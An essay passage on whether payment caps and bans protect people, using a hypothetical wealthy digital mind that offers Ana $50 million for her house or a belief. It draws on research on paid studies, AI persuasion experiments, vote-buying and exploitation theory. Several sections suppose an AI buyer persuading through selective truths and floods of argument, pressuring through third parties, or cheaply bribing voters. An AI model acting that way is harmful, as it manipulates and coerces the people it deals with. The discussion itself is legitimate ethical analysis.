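A large payment can even make people more careful. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three online experiments, run in 2007 and 2008, that varied the payment for potentially risky studies and measured how interested people were in joining and how risky they thought the studies were. Cynthia Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio that people judged the better-paid studies to be riskier and considered the information about them more carefully. People seem to reason that nobody would pay so much for something safe. *Pill or bill?* (Hoffart and Scheibehenne, 2019) notes that earlier research on risk found the same association between high rewards and high risks.

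This caution would help Ana only if a higher price really indicated more danger. A hospital with a limited budget will usually pay more only when it has to. But $50 million is little to a buyer that expects to make $10 billion from her plot, and such a buyer might offer the same sum for a harmless change to her mind as for a dangerous one. Ana could waste effort looking for a danger that isn't there, or be put off a deal that is good for her. Ambuehl's students couldn't infer danger from their payment, because they knew that chance had set it, and they still did not need a cap.

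The evidence on lying is more mixed than the evidence on risk. Al and colleagues cite several studies in which money led volunteers to hide things that would have kept them out of a trial. But they also cite research by Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues that suggests larger payments do not cause more deception than smaller ones. If that is right, a cap on payments would do little to stop people lying unless it made the payments hardly worth having.

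### From $500 to $50 million

*The effectiveness of incentives for research participation* (Abdelazeem, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such payments with 6,253 participants in total. The payments ranged from $2 to $500, and Ana's $50 million is 100,000 times the largest. Nobody in these studies could have used the money to stop working, move their parents to a better home or pay for a child's treatment.

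Ambuehl defends his use of small stakes by arguing that undue inducement depends on how the payment compares with the unpleasantness of the task, and that even $30 biased what students wanted to hear. The sums also mattered somewhat to his participants, since €80 was nearly a tenth of a student's monthly living expenses, estimated by the University of Cologne at €832. Bioethics Today's *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter in favour of better pay, adds that studies in low-income countries found no convincing evidence of undue influence even where payments were substantial compared with average incomes.

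This defence works if a fortune affects the mind in the same way as a month's wages, only more strongly, which may not be true. Ambuehl himself mentions that people can "choke" under the pressure of high stakes, and that his experiments may not have triggered this. A person offered $50 million may also think about things that someone offered $30 would not, such as what her family will say if she refuses. But she also has more reason to take her time and can afford better advice. We cannot learn from small experiments which of these effects would be larger.

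The harms were also limited. A student who regretted eating a silkworm pupa had a few unpleasant minutes. Five students, all in the $30 group, went back on their agreement and lost the promised payment and $20 of their fee. A smoker who regretted joining Halpern's trial could leave it. By contrast, if a buyer removes a person's conviction, the loss may be permanent.

The difference affects measurement as well as the size of the harm. Ambuehl could find the students' informed prices because he let them handle the insects before they had to swallow any. Ana cannot try out a changed mind and then return to her old one to decide what the change is worth. If researchers asked her afterwards, her price would reflect the change itself. The best they could do beforehand would be to introduce her to people who had made the same change, and to ask those people and their friends what had become different.

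Ambuehl's method would work well for the sale of Ana's house. She could spend a month looking at other houses, then name the lowest price she would accept for her own.

### When the buyer does the persuading

Ambuehl's advisers had no stake in what the participants did, and the participants knew exactly how often each adviser was wrong. In Halpern's trials, independent boards had reviewed what the researchers told patients. Ana, by contrast, might get most of her information about a change to her mind from the digital mind that wants her to accept it, and she would not know how often it was wrong.

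AI systems are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

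The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an ordinary chat did, but the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

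The fourth experiment is closer to a decision about money. Each of its 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, or to an AI system about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

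A pound is very little, and people may have been happy to give away a bonus they had only just received. The experiment also reversed Ana's situation, since the AI asked for money and had none to offer. But it does show that an AI can change what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. So even if Ana's stated opinion of a deal had hardly changed, an AI might still have influenced what she did.

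Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they can write. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words. The AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the systems down and limited them to messages of human length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

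People were also poor at noticing when the claims were wrong. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how often it said something inaccurate. The buyer in Ana's case tells the truth, which removes part of this danger. But it could still choose which truths to tell her first, answer each of her doubts with five good arguments, and never raise a doubt she had not thought of.

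The effect seems to weaken considerably over time. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and the AI systems' effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they gave participants another £1. Those who had talked to Claude no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to the canvassers or had an unrelated chat.

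These results give some support to a waiting period before Ana signs. If a persuasive conversation had swayed her, she might feel differently a few months later. But the buyer would have to leave her alone in the meantime, or at least say nothing new in favour of the deal. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations prolong the effect. Limiting the length and speed of the buyer's messages might also help.

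None of these experiments combined a very large payment with a highly skilled persuader who had a stake in the outcome. The two effects might add up, or they might strengthen each other if someone who already hopes to accept $50 million especially welcomes arguments for doing so. Ambuehl's students preferred the encouraging video even though nobody with a stake in their choice had recommended it.

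### What this means for payment caps

Ambuehl's results make it hard to defend a cap as protection against bad decisions. In his experiments, low payments did not prevent bad decisions, and people gained less from good ones. Halpern's trials with real patients support the same conclusion. In the case of the house, a $1 million cap would cost Ana $49 million to prevent a mistake she is very unlikely to make.

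Despite these results, a cap could still help in some cases. For example, a buyer might want to remove a conviction from 100 people. Ten of them care little about it and would sell for $500,000. The other ninety would want $60 million if they thought clearly, but are so excited by an offer of $50 million that they accept. At $50 million, the ten gain $495 million in total and the ninety lose $900 million. With a cap of $1 million, if the ninety then refuse, the ten still gain $5 million and nobody loses. The cap is then better than both the uncapped offer and a ban.

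This happens only if the high payment attracts many people who lose a lot even after counting the money. Ambuehl looked for that pattern with insects and risky bets and did not find it. Nobody knows whether it would appear with $50 million and a permanent change to the mind. Even if it did, the buyer could solve the problem by raising its offer to $61 million, as long as money could compensate the ninety.

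Al and colleagues set their 100-euro limit for a different reason, to protect people from joining a trial against their own will. Ambuehl's test does not address this concern, because it counts an outcome as good if the person values the money more than what they give up for it, and he says questions of autonomy and consent need separate research. Al and colleagues would allow some payments above their limit so that researchers could study these questions in real trials.

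Their other argument for a cap is that large payments would put more of the burden of research on the poor. The evidence from patients gives this little support. In Halpern's 2004 survey, larger payments had more effect on wealthier patients than on poorer ones, and in his 2021 trials their effect did not differ significantly by income. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payments were associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. Much less research covers healthy people who volunteer repeatedly.

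If regulators wanted to limit digital minds' offers because people might harm themselves by accepting, they would therefore first need to decide how bad that harm could be. They have little reason to restrict the price of something like a house, since a seller can learn what she is giving up and replace most of it. For an irreversible change to the mind, they might give losses so much weight that, under Ambuehl's own test, they should forbid it at any price. A cap of a few thousand dollars would still let the buyer make such changes to people who were poor enough to accept, or who had been persuaded by its arguments instead of money.

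## Can an extra option leave a person worse off?

A common objection to caps and bans is that taking options away from people can't do them any good. If Ana doesn't want to sell a conviction, she can ignore the buyer's offer, and if she does want to sell, the offer makes her better off. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes, gives this as the reason more choice seems better than less.

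Let s be the value of Ana's life to her as it is, and x its value if she takes up the new option. She will choose whichever is larger, so with the option she gets

max(s, x)

which cannot be less than s. This assumes that she chooses well and that choosing costs her nothing. It also assumes that saying no leaves her with exactly the s she would have had if nobody had asked, and that other people do not treat her differently because she could say yes. Finally, the buyer must not be making offers to other people that change s.

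Ambuehl's experiments tested whether people choose well. The philosophers and economists who think that extra options can be harmful mostly accept that people choose well, but reject one of the other assumptions.

### Being able to say yes

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. The philosopher David Velleman retells the point in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), using the example of a union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut. An employer who wants an agreement has to offer one without a cut. If the members allow their leader to accept a cut, the employer can hold out for it.

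Suppose a cut would cost the members 5 and a strike would cost them 20. The leader makes the best choice open to him and accepts the cut. The members are still 5 worse off than if he had never had permission to accept it.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin applied the idea outside negotiation in his 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?* One of his examples is a night cashier in a convenience store. The cashier does not want to be able to open the safe, because robbers have less reason to point a gun at someone who can't give them the money.

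The threat to close the only road to Ana's house works in the same way. If the house belonged to a trust that could never sell it, the buyer would gain nothing by closing the road. But then the house also couldn't be sold for the $50 million. Ana should want to be unable to sell only if she expects more threats than good offers. Where courts protect people from threats, a homeowner should usually want to be able to sell.

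The balance is different for a conviction. At present nobody can remove a specific belief from someone's mind, so nobody has a reason to threaten Ana into agreeing to it. If a safe procedure existed, a generous buyer could pay her to undergo it, but an abusive husband or a government could also pressure her to. A ban on paying people to undergo the procedure would stop the buyer but not the husband or the government.

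### Having to explain a refusal

Dworkin also thought that choosing has drawbacks. It takes time and worry, and it makes the chooser responsible for the result. Pomona College's notes discuss his example of parents whose unborn child has Down's syndrome. Now that doctors can detect the condition and the law allows abortion, having such a child is more a matter of choice than it was, and parents who would once have met only with sympathy may have to explain why they had the child.

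The time and worry matter little here, since few people would pay much to avoid a month of thinking about a $50 million offer. *Do we have too much choice?*, a recent defence of wider choice, also finds no good evidence that extra choice stops being valuable once people have enough of it. Responsibility matters more, because it can change what it is like to refuse.

Velleman uses a dinner invitation to explain how an extra option can leave a person worse off. Once invited, the guest can no longer stay away without refusing. He may prefer going to refusing and still wish that nobody had invited him.

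Velleman's main concern is a legal right to euthanasia. He assumes that patients never make mistakes, so that only people who are better off dying will choose to die. At present, others treat a sick man's existence as a given that he has to cope with. If he has a right to die on request, they may see him as staying alive by choice and expect him to justify it. The people whose company makes his life worth living often bear the burden of his care. He may expect them to find his reasons weak, and fear that they will stop respecting him. He could then reasonably choose to die, even though he would have preferred not to have the choice.

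He can be under this pressure without anyone saying anything. Velleman compares it to duelling in a society obsessed with honour, where a man accepts a challenge because declining would disgrace him. If duels were impossible, not fighting one would not disgrace him.

If s′ is the value of the person's life after refusing, the harmful case is

s′ < x < s

The person is right to accept, because x is greater than s′, but is worse off than if nobody had made the offer.

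The sale of Ana's house can't fit this pattern, because $50 million leaves her $49.6 million better off than before the buyer called, but an offer for her conviction can. Suppose again that she would want $200 million to give it up, and the buyer offers $50 million. Accepting would leave her $150 million worse off by her own valuation, so she would normally refuse. But her husband knows about the offer and wants to stop working, and she is sure he would leave her if she turned it down. If losing him would be as bad for her as losing $170 million, she does better to accept.

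This is not an undue inducement in Emanuel's sense, because she thought clearly. In effect, the offer reduced her reservation price from $200 million to $30 million by making the consequences of refusing so bad. A larger offer could reduce it further, since turning down $1 billion is harder to explain to a husband than turning down $5,000.

*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* replies to Velleman that a right to die does not coerce the dying. That may be correct, but his 1992 argument is that the option harms patients, which it could do without coercing them. A better reply is that he gives no evidence of how many patients would feel this pressure, while some patients certainly suffer because they cannot get help to die. Velleman accepts that some would rightly welcome the option, favours euthanasia in some cases, and says he has not weighed his argument against everything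 on the other side. But he thinks no statute could pick out the patients who would welcome the choice, so he would at most permit doctors to offer it, without giving patients a right to demand it.

Asking people whether they want the choice doesn't solve the problem, because the question can put them in the same awkward position. A register for people who do not want offers for their convictions has this weakness, since Ana's husband could ask her why she had signed it. It would be somewhat better to let buyers approach only people on a list of volunteers, because most people would be off the list without having decided anything, but he could still ask Ana why she wasn't on it.

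The buyer could instead make its offer in secret, so that nobody else would know if she refused. But then she could not ask her friends for advice, which is one of the best protections against deciding badly.

Velleman also thinks that an option can create a real obligation, which is why people sometimes turn down an unrequested favour as "too much to ask". They don't want the other person to feel bound to provide it. When Ana's child is ill and nobody will buy her conviction, she has no duty to find the missing $1.5 million, because she can't. An offer that covers the treatment may give her a duty to sell, but it would be strange to call the offer harmful for that reason, since it also gives her a way to save the child.

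### Organ sales by people in poverty

People in poverty may be especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Defenders of a market in organs from living donors say that if poor people would choose to sell a kidney, a ban makes them worse off in their own eyes, and that overruling them is paternalistic. In *Imposing options on people in poverty*, the philosopher Simon Rippon (2014) calls this the "Laissez-Choisir Argument" and argues that it is mistaken, because a seller may be right to prefer selling once there is a market, but that doesn't mean she is better off than she would have been without one.

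Suppose a tenant owes her landlord $3,000. A rich tenant could pay at once, but this one has no savings and nothing to sell, so he gives her another year. If she could sell a kidney for $5,000, he might demand the money now. Selling might then be better for her than eviction, but she would have preferred to keep both kidneys and have the extra year.

The standard reply is that a ban takes away what may be a poor person's best option. Radcliffe Richards gives the example of a father who sells a kidney to send his children to school. If no creditor is pressing him, he only loses by the ban. Rippon's argument shows that the market could harm the tenant while helping the father, not that the father is mistaken about his own interests. To choose between them, we would need to know how many people are in each position and how much they gain or lose. The critics Rippon later replied to included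 even Dworkin, who had argued that more choice is not always better.

The law could also leave the market open and directly limit the pressure to sell. It could forbid landlords, courts and welfare offices to treat a kidney as an asset that a debtor could sell, much as bankruptcy laws often let people keep the tools of their trade. That would protect the tenant from being evicted for not selling her kidney, without stopping the father. It would do less about pressure from relatives.

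If people could sell their convictions, they would need a similar rule. Without one, a charity that pays for children's treatment might turn Ana away because she could raise the money by having her mind altered. She would be worse off even if she never spoke to a buyer.

### When other people accept

Offers to other people can change Ana's situation too. Economists often hold that the state should not stop a contract if adults enter it voluntarily and it harms nobody else. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, calls this the principle of free contract and accepts it as a good default. But he argues that a large number of contracts of the same kind can harm many people, even if one such contract alone would harm nobody.

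Basu's examples include the "yellow-dog" contract, in which American workers gave up the right to join a union in exchange for a job. Employers commonly used these contracts until a 1932 law made them illegal. A single worker who signs gets a job he wants and has no noticeable effect on anyone else. But if every firm may ask for the same promise, jobs that don't require it may come to offer such bad terms that the workers who care most about unions are worse off. Basu does not claim to have shown that this happened, and says that finding out would require a realistic model of the labour market.

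He does prove that it is logically possible. In his model there are infinitely many people, and half of them would gain g by signing a contract. Everyone enjoys general conditions worth h if a finite number of people sign, and a lower amount ℓ if an infinite number do. One more signature never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so no single contract hurts anybody. Everyone who would gain by signing therefore signs. If they all gain the same amount, even the signers end up worse off than under a ban when

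g < h − ℓ

For example, if g is 3 and h − ℓ is 10, the signers are 7 worse off than under a ban and the others are 10 worse off.

No society is infinite, so Basu offers a second version for a finite one. Most people can't tell a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar from one with n + 1, but they can tell when someone has added a great many. Similarly, other people may not notice the effect of one extra contract, although they notice the effect of a thousand. A sceptic could say that every grain does change the coffee slightly, so every contract does a little harm and there is nothing new here. But the sceptic and Basu would agree that a government that judges the contracts one at a time will see no reason to stop any of them, and will end up with conditions that everyone dislikes.

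Basu would ban such contracts mainly to protect people who don't want to sign them, whereas the worry about undue inducement concerns the people who do sign. Suppose digital employers pay a bonus to any worker who lets them add a feeling of loyalty to her mind. She may understand the change and never regret it. But if a colleague finds the change repugnant, and discovers a few years later that the remaining jobs without it barely pay his rent, he has a complaint even if she made no mistake.

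A general ban can sometimes help the people it restricts. Basu and a co-author had earlier argued this about child labour. If the law stops only one poor family from sending a child to work, the family loses the child's wages and gets nothing in return. If the law stops every family, employers have to compete for adults, adult wages rise, and the families may be better off. But Basu warns that a ban in the wrong circumstances could leave children malnourished or push them into prostitution.

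A buyer who wants land can use one sale to lower the price of the next. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies a single buyer who offers contracts to a group of people. The more members of the group remain free of contracts, the better off each free member is. If the buyer can approach each person only once, he first makes good offers to several people at the same time, then approaches the rest one by one with much lower offers, close to the least that anyone could have by staying free. If he can return to people who refused, the group can hold him off for a while but eventually has to give in, and its members end up worse off than if they had all stayed free.

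A simpler case shows why the low offers work. Suppose Ana lives on a street of ten households that share a shop and a school bus. Each house is worth $40,000 to its owner for every household still on the street, including the owner's own, so it is worth $400,000 when all ten are there and only $40,000 when one is left. A buyer visits each household once, and everyone knows that the buyer would pay more than $400,000 for any of the houses if it had to.

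Ana gets the first visit. She realises that if she refuses, the buyer will buy out the other nine households at any price, leaving her with no neighbours and a house worth only $40,000 to her. So she accepts $41,000. Her neighbours all reason the same way. The buyer gets the whole street for $410,000, although the houses were worth $4 million to their owners. Each household is $359,000 worse off than if the buyer had never come.

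A promise among the neighbours to refuse would not help unless a court would enforce it. If nine of them kept the promise, the buyer could offer the tenth $401,000 to break it. The ninth household could foresee this and would sell for a little over $360,000, and so on back to Ana.

The buyer who offers Ana $50 million is not doing this to her. But if she alone accepts and moves away, each of the nine neighbours loses $40,000 ($360,000 in total) without having received an offer. A buyer with $10 billion at stake could easily compensate them. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) finds more generally that when a principal publicly commits to separate contracts, the outcome can be inefficient because the contracts affect what people get if they refuse.

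### Buying votes for almost nothing

Offers can do even more damage when a group decides by vote. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours for a very low price and cover it with houses, which all three would hate. The neighbours decide by majority vote. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for almost nothing.

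The same method works for larger groups. Suppose 101 people vote on a measure that needs 51 votes, and each of them will lose 100 if it passes. A briber promises 101 to anyone whose yes vote proves decisive, and 1 to every other yes voter. Each voter faces these results:

| How many of the other 100 vote yes | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly 50 | 0 | −100 + 101 = 1 |
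| 51 or more | −100 | −100 + 1 = −99 |

Each person is better off by 1 voting yes, whatever the others do, so all 101 vote yes. The measure would still have passed if any one person had voted no, so no vote is decisive. The briber pays 101 in total, and each voter ends up 99 worse off, for a combined loss of 9,999. The briber would profit even if the measure were worth only 150 to it.

Given how everyone else votes, each voter gains 1 from their own offer, but loses 100 because of the offers made to the other voters. A cap on payments would not protect them, because the payments are already tiny and could be even smaller if the briber had smaller coins.

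If the briber could only promise a fixed sum for each yes vote, it would have to pay 51 people slightly more than 100 each, or over 5,100. The cheaper method works only if voters believe the briber could pay every decisive voter. If exactly 51 people voted yes, each of their votes would be decisive and the briber would owe them 5,151 in total. A very rich digital mind could credibly promise much larger sums and would not have to pay them.

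Dal Bó examines several defences. Talking to one another does not help the voters, because voting yes is still best for each of them whatever the others have said. A binding agreement to punish yes voters would help. A unanimity rule would also help, because every yes vote would then be decisive, but it would let one person block any measure. Under a secret ballot, the briber cannot find out who voted yes, so it can pay only according to the result, and the cost returns to about 5,100.

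Bribery also costs more if voters feel guilty about voting yes. If each voter would feel as bad about voting yes as about losing 20, whether or not the measure passed, the briber would have to pay at least 2,020. A rival briber on the other side would normally end cheap bribery, but Dal Bó notes that such a rival might never appear if entering the contest cost something.

Dal Bó proves these results mathematically and does not test them on real voters. He suggests that they could help explain why some American interest groups received political benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spent. Other explanations are possible, for example that the politicians already agreed with those groups. Dal Bó also thinks it would be hard to rig a general election this way, because the briber would probably have to advertise its bribes in the mass media.

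Even if a digital mind could talk privately to every voter without needing the mass media, it would still need to know how they voted. Ballot secrecy could therefore matter more than the rules about what people may accept for their votes. If Ana could reliably prove how she had voted, the buyer might not need to offer her $50 million.

### Is the consent defective?

Dal Bó's voters have been harmed, but it is hard to find a flaw in their consent. Nobody has threatened or deceived them. A voter who said no would lose only 1, so she can't complain that she had no acceptable alternative. If a court cancelled only her agreement, the measure would still pass and she would lose her payment as well. She objects that the briber was free to make such offers to everyone, which all 101 voters would gladly have forbidden beforehand.

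Velleman's 1992 argument likewise does not depend on defective consent. He denies that it is paternalistic, because his aim is to avoid harming patients by giving them the option, not to protect them from their own bad choices. A later version of *Against the Right to Die* adds that conditions bad enough to justify euthanasia usually impair a person's ability to decide. This added argument challenges the patient's consent and would need medical evidence. A patient with a perfectly clear mind could still suffer the harm he described in 1992.

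Basu thinks that some harmful offers are coercive. He describes a village where a labourer gains 10, say, from trading with a merchant. A landlord offers the labourer work on terrible terms, and threatens to stop trading with the merchant if the merchant serves the labourer after he refuses. Refusing would now leave the labourer with nothing from either of them, so he accepts terms that leave him almost 10 worse off than before. The landlord has only decided whom to trade with, which he has a right to do. Basu still calls this coercion if the labourer has a moral right to what he was getting from the merchant. For yellow-dog contracts, however, he assumes that the workers sign voluntarily and argues that a ban may be justified anyway.

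A digital mind could copy the landlord on a larger scale by telling every shop and hospital in the city not to serve Ana if she refuses to sell. In the original example, it promises to leave her as she was, and that promise has to cover what it asks other people to do.

Theories of coercion and voluntariness disagree about the street of ten houses. If living alone on an empty street would be unacceptable, then on Olsaretti's account Ana sells non-voluntarily for $41,000. Raising the price of an offer does not by itself make refusing unacceptable, but buying out the neighbours can. Refusing may also be unacceptable if it would end her marriage. Zimmerman would have grounds to call the low offer coercive, because the buyer's other purchases keep Ana from the better position she had before. On Wertheimer's test the offer probably isn't coercive, because Ana has no right to have her neighbours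 stay.

Even a court that agreed with Olsaretti or Zimmerman would have trouble helping Ana through her contract alone. If it cancelled her sale but not the other nine, she would give back $41,000 and return to an empty street.

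## When is a deal that benefits both sides still exploitative?

If a court cancelled the $50 million sale instead, Ana would lose far more, because she would return $50 million and get back a house that is worth $400,000 to her. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and she is glad to sell, so any complaint she has must be that the buyer took unfair advantage of her while making her rich.

Taking advantage of something is not always unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. An exploiter also has to gain something from the victim. Doctors who insult medical students abuse them without gaining from it, but a hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay may be exploiting them.

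### Better off, but not by enough

Alan Wertheimer argued that people can exploit someone who agrees to the deal and gains from it. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets a man who will sell her a bottle of water for $1,000. She would die without it, so she pays, and she is much better off than with no deal. Most people still think he exploits her. If a fair price would have been $5, she is $995 worse off than she would have been with a fair deal.

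Let r be Ana's reservation price, f the fair price for her house, and p what the buyer pays. If p lies between r and f, she gains

p − r

compared with no deal, and misses out on

f − p

compared with a fair deal. If f were $1 billion, she would gain $49.6 million and miss out on $950 million. If f were $50 million or less, she would have no complaint. Wertheimer thought the fair price was the one a competitive market would produce, which is hard to work out for a plot that only one buyer badly wants.

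Unfairness alone may not be enough for exploitation. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that nearly every deal is a little unfair to somebody, and that usually neither side knows which one is getting too much. It would be odd to call half of all shoppers exploiters, so he adds that the exploiter must believe, or ought to have believed, that its gains wrong the other person. A shopper can often plead ignorance, but that would be harder for a digital mind that had estimated the lowest price Ana would accept and knew what the plot was worth to it.

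### How wrong it is, and whether others may stop it

Wertheimer separated the *moral weight* of exploitation, or how seriously wrong it is, from its *moral force*, or the reasons it gives people to act, including reasons for the state to step in. A man who sells water to disaster victims at $12 a bottle may be behaving badly, but if the police send him home, his customers go thirsty. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that banning such deals can leave a vulnerable person with "an even worse fate than being exploited".

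In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends what he calls the Reasonable View, that an employer can wrong workers by exploiting them even though outsiders should not act to end the arrangement. Similarly, someone could think that the buyer treats Ana unfairly and still object to a court that took her $50 million away.

Wertheimer did think that interfering with an exploitative deal could sometimes help the victim. If the law forbids the only available rescuer from charging an exorbitant price, he may offer a reasonable one instead. This doesn't work in a highly competitive market, where nobody can afford to offer better terms. But if a law made Ana's buyer pay at least $1 billion, the buyer would still make $9 billion from the plot, so it would probably pay. The law would hurt Ana only if the buyer went elsewhere.

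The state could also step in if Ana knew that $50 million was better than nothing but did not know the buyer would pay more. A regulator could simply tell her.

### If the buyer may ignore Ana

Suppose the buyer had never contacted Ana. Nobody would accuse it of wronging her, yet she would be $49.6 million worse off than if it had bought her house. This suggests an argument that the purchase can't be wrong:

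1. The buyer may leave Ana alone.
2. She agrees to sell for $50 million, which leaves both her and the buyer better off than if it had left her alone.
3. Nobody else ends up worse off.
4. A deal that both sides agree to, that benefits them both and that harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than no deal.
5. So buying the house for $50 million is no worse than leaving Ana alone.
6. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is also permissible.
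7. So the buyer may buy the house for $50 million.

The first five steps apply the *non-worseness claim*. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used similar reasoning to defend people who sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. Their customers are better off than if the sellers had stayed at home, and we don't usually blame people for staying at home. He makes the same point about sweatshops. It seems strange to blame the companies that run them for low pay more than we blame companies that create no jobs in poor countries.

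The argument does not cover the sale of Ana's vote, because that sale may leave other citizens worse off. It covers the sale of her house only if the buyer compensates any neighbours who are worse off after she leaves. The argument seems even stronger in the hardship variant, since a buyer that ignored Ana would leave her child untreated. But in that case it is also less obvious that the buyer is permitted to ignore her.

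### Could ignoring her be wrong too?

The non-worseness claim compares a deal with doing nothing, so it can make exploitation look better or make doing nothing look worse. Horton (2019) asks in *The Exploitation Problem* whether we should leave people to suffer if the alternative is to exploit them. Muñoz describes Horton's example in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. A stranger, Bob, needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. You could give him the money, but you offer it only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, sixteen hours a day, without breaks. Bob would rather do this than go blind.

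Horton thinks that exploiting Bob is wrong, but that keeping the $1,000 and leaving him to go blind is also wrong. Bob's work is worth much more than $1,000 to you, so you could use the difference to give him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong to let someone suffer a serious harm that you could prevent without breaking another moral rule or leaving anybody, including yourself, worse off.

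In the hardship variant, Horton's principle makes it wrong for the buyer to ignore Ana, because the buyer could pay enough for the child's treatment and still make billions from the plot. The principle also limits how little the buyer may pay. With $100,000 in savings, Ana needs $1.9 million from the sale to cover the $2 million treatment. At that price, she would save her child but have no house and no savings, which the buyer could easily prevent by paying more. At $50 million, she would have $48.1 million left after paying for the treatment, and the buyer would owe her nothing more under the principle.

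The principle does not help comfortable Ana, because a buyer that ignores her does not leave her to suffer a significant harm. The buyer is therefore still permitted to ignore her, and the argument for paying her $50 million still holds.

Muñoz objects that an exploiter may be unable to break even. Foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, for example, may work fifteen hours a day, six days a week, and have to leave if they quit and cannot find a new employer within two weeks. The government could treat them better, but it may not know of any fairer policy that would leave it no worse off, or be able to get one passed. The objection is weaker when the buyer is very rich and values the plot at $10 billion, because it could pay any sum up to that amount without making a loss. It would matter more for a poor digital mind that earned only its running costs and hired a desperate human.

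Muñoz himself replies by rejecting step 6. He discusses Horton's example of a building about to collapse on two children. You can save one child by holding open a small escape route, or both by holding open a larger one, and either way you will lose both arms. Most people think that you may save nobody, since you would lose your arms, but that it would be wrong to save only one child when you could save both for the same sacrifice. Yet saving one is surely not worse than saving none. If so, an act can be wrong even though it is no worse than a permissible one.

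Muñoz explains this by the cost to the rescuer. Losing your arms can justify saving nobody, but it can't justify saving one child instead of two. He thinks the same approach solves the problem of exploitation. It applies less well to Ana's sale. The buyer would make a large profit even at $1 billion, so the cost of dealing with her can't explain why the buyer may ignore her. Ignoring her would need some other justification, such as a general freedom to choose whom to trade with.

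### A duty to be fair if one deals at all

Many philosophers think the buyer has no duty to deal with Ana, but must deal fairly if it does. We accept a similar duty in hiring. A company need not hire anyone, but if it hires men and women for the same job, it must not pay the women less, even if every woman is better off with the job than without it.

Wertheimer rejected the non-worseness claim for a reason of this kind. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* explains it with Wertheimer's example of a marriage in which the husband relies unfairly on his wife's unpaid care and housework. He had no obligation to marry her, and she may be happier than when she was single. But once they are married he has new duties to her, so we should compare the marriage with a fair one, not with her being single. Ana's house sale is a single exchange between strangers and creates much weaker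 ties. The sale of her vote would last for the rest of her life, so it would be somewhat more like the marriage.

This view is difficult to combine with other things people believe. In *Exploitation’s grounding problem* (2024), Ferguson discusses the conflict under the name he gave it in earlier work, the *paradox of exploitation*. Each of these claims looks plausible:

- Unfair deals are wrong.
- A deal that both sides agree to and gain from is better than no deal.
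- Permissible acts are better than wrong ones.
- People don't usually have to make a deal just because both sides would gain.

Suppose the fair price for Ana's house is $1 billion, so paying her $50 million is wrong. Ignoring her is worse than paying her $50 million, so ignoring her must also be wrong. But then the buyer would wrong everyone it could have bought something from at a profit but didn't, and people would do wrong whenever they passed up a good bargain.

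Ferguson earlier proposed replacing the claim that every beneficial deal is better than no deal with a weaker one: if beneficial deals are possible, at least one of them is better than no deal. It can then be better to pay Ana $1 billion than to ignore her, and better to ignore her than to pay her $50 million. The low offer is so bad because the buyer could have made a fair one and chose not to.

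This makes the four claims consistent, but it has the strange implication that it was morally better for the buyer to leave Ana with her house and $100,000 than to give her $50 million, although she would much prefer the money. Muñoz's approach avoids this because it lets us call the unfair deal wrong without ranking it below no deal. The example of employers who pay women less shows that duties can begin with a deal, but not that breaking such a duty is always worse than making no deal.

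### Does Ana's consent settle it?

Ferguson now argues on different grounds that many such deals are permissible. He accepts that unfair terms normally wrong the person who gets them, but thinks her valid consent removes the wrong, just as consent turns theft into borrowing and assault into a boxing match. His conclusion would hold even if an unfair deal were worse than no deal.

One of Ferguson's examples is his own old smartwatch, which would have sold online for about $75. He thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If an owner may sell a watch for a fair price or give it away, it seems odd that the owner couldn't also agree to a price in between. People also consent to deals that leave them worse off, such as buying cigarettes or lottery tickets. Ferguson thinks that if their consent removes any complaint about the harm, Ana's consent should also remove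 any complaint about a deal that benefits her.

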